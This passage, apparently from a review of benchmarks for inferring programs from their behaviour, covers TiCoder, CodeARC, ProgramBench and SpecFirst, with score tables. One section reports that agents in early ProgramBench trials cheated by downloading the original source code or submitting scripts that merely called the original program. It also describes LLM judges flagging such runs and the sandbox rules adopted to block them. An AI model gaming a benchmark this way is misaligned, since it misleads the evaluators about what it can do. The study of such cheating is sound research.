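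More varied samples address this second problem. Accuracy was still rising when Chan and Cotterell increased the number of programs from 64 to 256. They also tried four prompts at several levels of randomness. Some of the prompts encourage the model to write different rules that fit the examples instead of the most obvious one. The best and worst combinations of prompt and randomness differed by 7 to 18 points depending on the model, a larger gap than the choice of inputs ever produced. No prompt was best for all models.

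Another idea is to ignore the model's confidence. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this in a guessing game where the model had to identify an animal by asking yes/no questions. At each step, it listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far. Treating all 20 as equally likely led to better questions than weighting them by the model's own probabilities, which suggests those probabilities were misleading.

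However, when Chan and Cotterell gave equal weight to all programs that fit the examples, the algorithm needed more examples and was no more accurate. Their test differs slightly from using a varied list of animals, in which each animal appears once. A model may write the same wrong function 30 times in 64 samples, and that function still counts 30 times if each sample has equal weight.

### When a person answers the questions

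Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues replace the reference code with a person in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. Their system, TiCoder, starts from a short description, such as a request for a function that recognises lowercase words joined with an underscore. A language model writes several programs and several possible tests. TiCoder then shows the user the test that comes closest to splitting the programs in half, perhaps whether `"aa_bb_cc"` should return true, and removes the programs that contradict the answer. If the answers are yes/no and the programs are equally likely, maximising expected information gain would select the same test.

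In a study, 15 programmers each worked on three tasks, in which they had to find the correct program, if there was one, among five suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time when they were asked no questions and 84% when they first judged whether two tests were right. When they had to supply the outputs themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement over being asked no questions. The programmers who answered questions had fewer programs left to check, which probably explains part of the benefit.

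People give the system more information when they supply an output than when they answer yes or no to a proposed one, but they also make more mistakes. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the output for `[1, 2, 4, 6]` correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3. A mistake like this makes the system discard every correct program, and later questions can't bring them back.

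Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on MBPP and HumanEval, using the reference code instead of a person to answer its questions. On MBPP, one yes/no question raised GPT-4-32k's pass@1 from 67.1% to 81.6%. Putting all the benchmark's tests for each problem into the prompt instead gave 80.9%. One well-chosen test therefore raised accuracy about as much as the whole set, though TiCoder also had 100 programs to choose from.

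A test can split the programs almost evenly and still remove none of them. One MBPP function calculates the ratio of zeros to other numbers in a list, and the test TiCoder ranked highest was whether an empty list gives 0. Of 80 different programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. TiCoder ignores crashes when it ranks tests, so it treated this as a nearly even split. But the reference code also crashes on an empty list. TiCoder treats that as the user having no opinion, so the test removed no programs. Chan and Cotterell's algorithm treats a crash as an ordinary output and would have removed the 19 programs that didn't crash.

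### Random, hand-picked and adversarial examples

A benchmark's score measures different things depending on where its examples come from. Random examples, like those in the C# experiment, show how well a model does with whatever evidence turns up. In the three-integer task, ten random examples fail to rule out "the first number is 1" about 49% of the time, "strictly increasing" 20% of the time and "at most" 16% of the time. A good score therefore depends heavily on the model having a prior over programs that already favours the target.

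People who pick examples by hand try to rule out such misunderstandings, so their choice of input is a clue. Suppose a model has to decide between "the third number equals the sum of the first two" and "strictly increasing", and is given (4, 9, 13) = true, which fits both rules. If the input is random, the example doesn't favour either rule, but if a person chose it, the sum rule is much more likely, because someone showing that the numbers increase would have little reason to pick a third number that equals the sum of the first two.

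*Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that uses this clue. It favours programs that a sensible person would have illustrated with the given examples. In a user study, people communicated more effectively with it than with a system that only checked whether programs were consistent with the examples. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) notes that users of such a system can give fewer examples. A benchmark with hand-picked examples therefore also tests how well a model understands what people mean by their examples. That is useful if the model will work for spreadsheet users, but less relevant to reverse engineering, where nobody chose the examples to explain anything.

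CodeARC's initial examples fall somewhere in between. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o write the inputs, which are varied but not chosen to rule out likely wrong guesses about the function.

Adversarial examples, meaning counterexamples to the model's own program, test whether the model can correct a mistake. They may reveal little beyond that mistake. If a model proposes "the first number is 1", the counterexample (4, 9, 13) = true refutes it but doesn't distinguish between "strictly increasing" and "each number is at most the next".

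They also make models harder to compare, because each model receives different examples. A model that proposes "strictly increasing" can get a counterexample that points towards the exact sum, while a model that has the exact sum but makes a mistake when the first number is 17 gets an example that starts with 17. A fixed set of further examples would give every model the same evidence, but it might not expose the second model's mistake. If that model's program returns false whenever the first number is 17, only four of the 9,261 possible triples would reveal it.

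## Rebuilding whole programs from their behaviour

The target function can also be a whole program. For a command-line program (one started by typing a command), the input is the command with its options, plus any files or text the program reads. The output is what the program prints, the files it writes, and its exit code, a number that indicates success or a kind of failure. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) turned 200 such programs into tasks. They range from small tools to programs as large as the SQLite database or the interpreter for the PHP language. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, while CodeARC's functions average 9.5 lines.

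In each task, a language model works as an agent that can run terminal commands over many steps. It gets a compiled program and its user documentation, but not the source code. It has to write a new program that behaves the same, in any programming language, and a script that builds it.

The agent can run the original program on any input, so it can make as many membership queries as fit into 1,000 steps and six hours. No checker gives it counterexamples, but it can look for them by running its own program and the original on the same input and comparing the results.

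### Making the hidden tests

Yang and colleagues took the programs from open-source projects on GitHub, mostly written in Rust, Go, C or C++. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 compiled each program and removed details of its internals from the documentation. It also wrote the hidden tests:

1. The agent studies the source code, the documentation and any existing tests, then writes tests that run the program and check what it does.
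2. It measures which lines of the source code the tests have run, and writes more tests for the lines they missed.
3. Software flags weak tests, such as those that check only the exit code, and the agent revises them.
4. The researchers discard any test that the original program doesn't pass every time, and any test that a dummy program passes.

One test for zstd, a compression tool, compresses random bytes, changes one byte of the result, and checks that zstd detects the damage.

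Step 3 reduced the share of a task's tests that a dummy program passed from 18.5% to 3.7% on average. The finished benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task.

Any output that the original produces consistently counts as part of the target function, even the eighth decimal place of a calculation. Yang and colleagues chose this rule because they found it too subjective to separate meaningful behaviour from accidents of the code. Under the same rule, the crash on nested lists in CodeARC's duplicate check would count as correct behaviour. Yang and colleagues examined five programs where details such as rounding could plausibly decide whether a test passed, and found no tests that depended on those details.

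### Keeping the source code out of reach

In early trials with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes worked out which project a program came from and downloaded its source code. Occasionally an agent submitted a short script that simply called the original program.

Yang and colleagues first allowed internet access but forbade cheating, and tried to detect it afterwards. Nine language-model judges reviewed the commands from each run. A majority flagged cheating in 36% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% by Claude Opus 4.6, 20% by Gemini 3 Flash and 1% by GPT-5 mini. However, the judges often disagreed. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of libraries that the original program used, but not the program's own code. Five of the nine judges classified this as cheating.

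The final version has no internet access. The agent can run the original program but can't read its file, which rules out decompilers (tools that turn a compiled program back into source code). The rules also forbid tools that trace the program's internal operations. Before scoring, software deletes every copy of the original, so a script that calls it will fail.

### Full matches and partial scores

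A task counts as resolved only if the new program passes every hidden test. None of the nine models in the first paper resolved a single task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the tasks, followed by Opus 4.6 with 2.5% and Sonnet 4.6 with 1.6%. The other six models never reached 95% on any task. They were Claude Haiku 4.5, two Gemini models and three GPT models, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were the strongest. Two months later, *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort had resolved one task out of 200.

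Requiring a program to pass every test is very strict when each task has hundreds of tests. If a program had a 99% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests, it would pass them all about once in 2,300 attempts. With a 99.9% chance per test, it would pass them all 46% of the time. Real failures are not independent, because one missing feature breaks every test that uses it.

Later papers therefore rely mainly on the average share of tests passed. Three of them, from autumn 2026, tried to raise that average by organising the work differently. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) added a controller that reviews finished work, lists possible next steps, and assigns the most promising one to agents that write and test code. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) let a lead agent delegate parts of the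 job to others. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested the delegation features built into commercial coding products.

| Model | Tasks | Single agent | Controller or team | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 42.0% | 48.7% | September, Dahal and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 58.0% | 71.5% | September, Dahal and colleagues |
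| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 65.5% | 67.2% | September, Dahal and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 49% | 56% | October, Samway and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 57.7% | 63.6% | October, Samway and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 76.2% | 77.4% | November, Lyu and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Sol | 30 | 69.5% | 71.0% | November, Lyu and colleagues |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30 | 79.5% | 84.2% | November, Lyu and colleagues |
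| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 90.7% | 95.5% | November, Lyu and colleagues |

These are all partial scores. Lyu and colleagues didn't use full matches, or even the 95% threshold, because on hard tasks nearly every run would have scored zero.

The same model can get very different scores. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.7% in October and 76.2% in November. In October it worked for an average of 2.5 minutes per task and cost $0.38. In November it had a higher reasoning setting, worked for 39 minutes and cost $5.69. Easier tasks probably don't explain the gap, because a third of the 30 tasks in November were hard, a larger share than in the full set. GPT-6 Sol scored lower than its predecessor in November, but it also stopped after only 18 minutes on average.

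Some of the gains from teams may be luck. When Lyu and colleagues repeated a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same task, the score changed by about 7 points on average, so an average gain of 1 or 2 points over 30 tasks is weak evidence that teams help. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from one task.

### Writing the behaviour down first

An ordinary agent switches back and forth between trying out the original program and writing code. SpecFirst, the system that Chen and colleagues built, separates the two:

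1. One agent explores the original and writes no code. It tries extreme inputs, causes errors on purpose, combines options, and compares the outputs for similar inputs.
2. When it judges that it has seen enough, it records the program's behaviour in a file with six headings: overview, options, input, output format, errors and edge cases.
3. A second agent, using the same model but starting with an empty conversation, receives the file, the documentation and the program. It writes the code, and can still run the original if something is unclear.

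Chen and colleagues ran this on all 200 tasks in July 2026 and compared it with a single agent using the same model:

| Model | Single agent | SpecFirst | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 59.0% | 65.1% | 130% |

The gains range from 2.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The paper's headline figures, 6.9% to 21.3%, are relative gains. With GPT-5.5, the number of tasks on which the new program passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 3 to 13.

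SpecFirst also uses more computation than the single agents, which could explain some of the gain. Chen and colleagues think this unlikely, because the single agents stopped on their own long before they reached any limit. But they might have improved if they had continued. Lyu and colleagues found that on atlas, a tool for managing database structure, Opus 5.5 stopped after an hour with 81.7% of the tests passed. When they made it continue for four hours in total, it reached 91.1%. A fairer comparison would have given the single agent as much computation as SpecFirst and told it to keep going.

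### Too little probing or poor coding

Agents often stop checking too soon. Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone on hard tasks, and in every one it stopped right after one of its own checks passed. When rebuilding skeema, a database tool, it never tested its program with an actual database.

They then added one sentence to the prompt telling the agent to try out the original's whole interface first, record the exact results, and check them all before finishing. On 16 hard tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 6.7 points, from a baseline of 56.4%. The median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for most of the improvement. The sentence made little difference to GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol already scored 73.5% without it and worked about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol before stopping.

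Samway and colleagues also found that a lack of information about the original program limited the agents more than a lack of programmers. They gave a GPT-5.6 Sol lead agent between 2 and 16 helpers running a cheaper model. When the helpers only explored the program and planned, going from 2 to 16 helpers raised the number of times they ran the original from 15 to 109 per task, and the score rose by 2.2 points. When the helpers wrote code, having more than four brought no further improvement.

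More probing doesn't help if the agent forgets what it found. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to rebuild gomplate, which fills in text templates and has a large library of functions. It read a complete list of the function groups in its fourth step, but never mentioned six of the groups again and left them out of its program, which failed 126 tests as a result. SpecFirst's file is meant to prevent such omissions.

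Even a correct description often isn't enough. Chen and colleagues examined 50 tests that SpecFirst's programs had failed:

- In 52% of cases, the file described the behaviour correctly and the code didn't follow it.
- In 40%, the description was missing, wrong or too vague. For example, the file might mention that invalid input causes an error without giving the exit code.
- In the remaining 8%, the cause was the test environment.

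With only 50 cases, the true share of coding errors could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 66%, so it's unclear which cause is more common. These programs also benefited from a separate exploration stage, so ordinary agents probably lose more tests to missing information.

On ProgramBench, an agent can know exactly what a program should do and still fail to implement it correctly, so a low score doesn't show that it failed to infer the behaviour. In the C# experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini could usually write the code once it had a full description.

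### Documentation, memory and gaps in the tests

ProgramBench combines programming by example with natural-language description, because the documentation describes much of the target function in words. Yang and colleagues found no hidden test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. The agent therefore knows which features to try, and mostly needs examples for details such as the wording of an error message. Yang and colleagues varied the benchmark by allowing internet access and, separately, by requiring a change of programming language, but they didn't test it without the documentation, so its contribution to the scores is unknown.

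Models may also remember the programs. The prompt instructs them to rely on observation even if they recognise the original, but no one can enforce this. SQLite's source code and manual are public and were very probably in the training data. About a fifth of the hidden tests come from the projects' own test suites.

Yang and colleagues tried to limit recall by requiring models to write each program in a different language from the original's. This makes it harder to copy code from memory, but a model that remembers what a program does can use that knowledge in any language. Scores fell for Opus 4.7 and 4.6, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and hardly changed for the others. The Opus scores may have fallen because the models could copy less code from memory, or because the other languages suited the tasks less well.

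Other results suggest that memorised source code explains little of the scores. Samway and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 models working alone wrote 86% to 92% of their programs in Python, although none of the original programs is written mainly in Python. In the first paper, two famous programs, the PHP interpreter and the audio and video tool FFmpeg, had some of the lowest scores, while small tools did better.

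The hidden tests cover some programs much better than others. In a sample of 100 projects, they ran 79.7% of the code on average, but only 46.7% of the code in FFmpeg and 13% in Doxygen, a documentation generator. Passing all the tests would therefore be especially weak evidence that a rebuilt version of a program like Doxygen matches the original.

### What this adds to the older function-level scores

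Unlike CodeARC, ProgramBench has scores for models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5. It also requires models to choose inputs that might prove them wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped testing too early, like the models in Ashok and colleagues' experiment with hidden functions.

Newer models seem to do better at this. Lyu and colleagues ran single agents on three hard tasks for many hours and told them to continue whenever they stopped. GPT-5.6 Sol passed a median of 75.2% of the tests and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 92.2%. These figures can't be converted into a CodeARC score, because a program that passes 92% of its tests may be missing one feature or have small mistakes in many places.

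The effect of the added sentence, which told GPT-5.6 Sol to explore more, suggests that the older scores may also depend on the prompt. CodeARC's prompt encourages models to use few requests, and o3-mini left most of its requests unused. It might have scored higher if the prompt had encouraged it to use them all.
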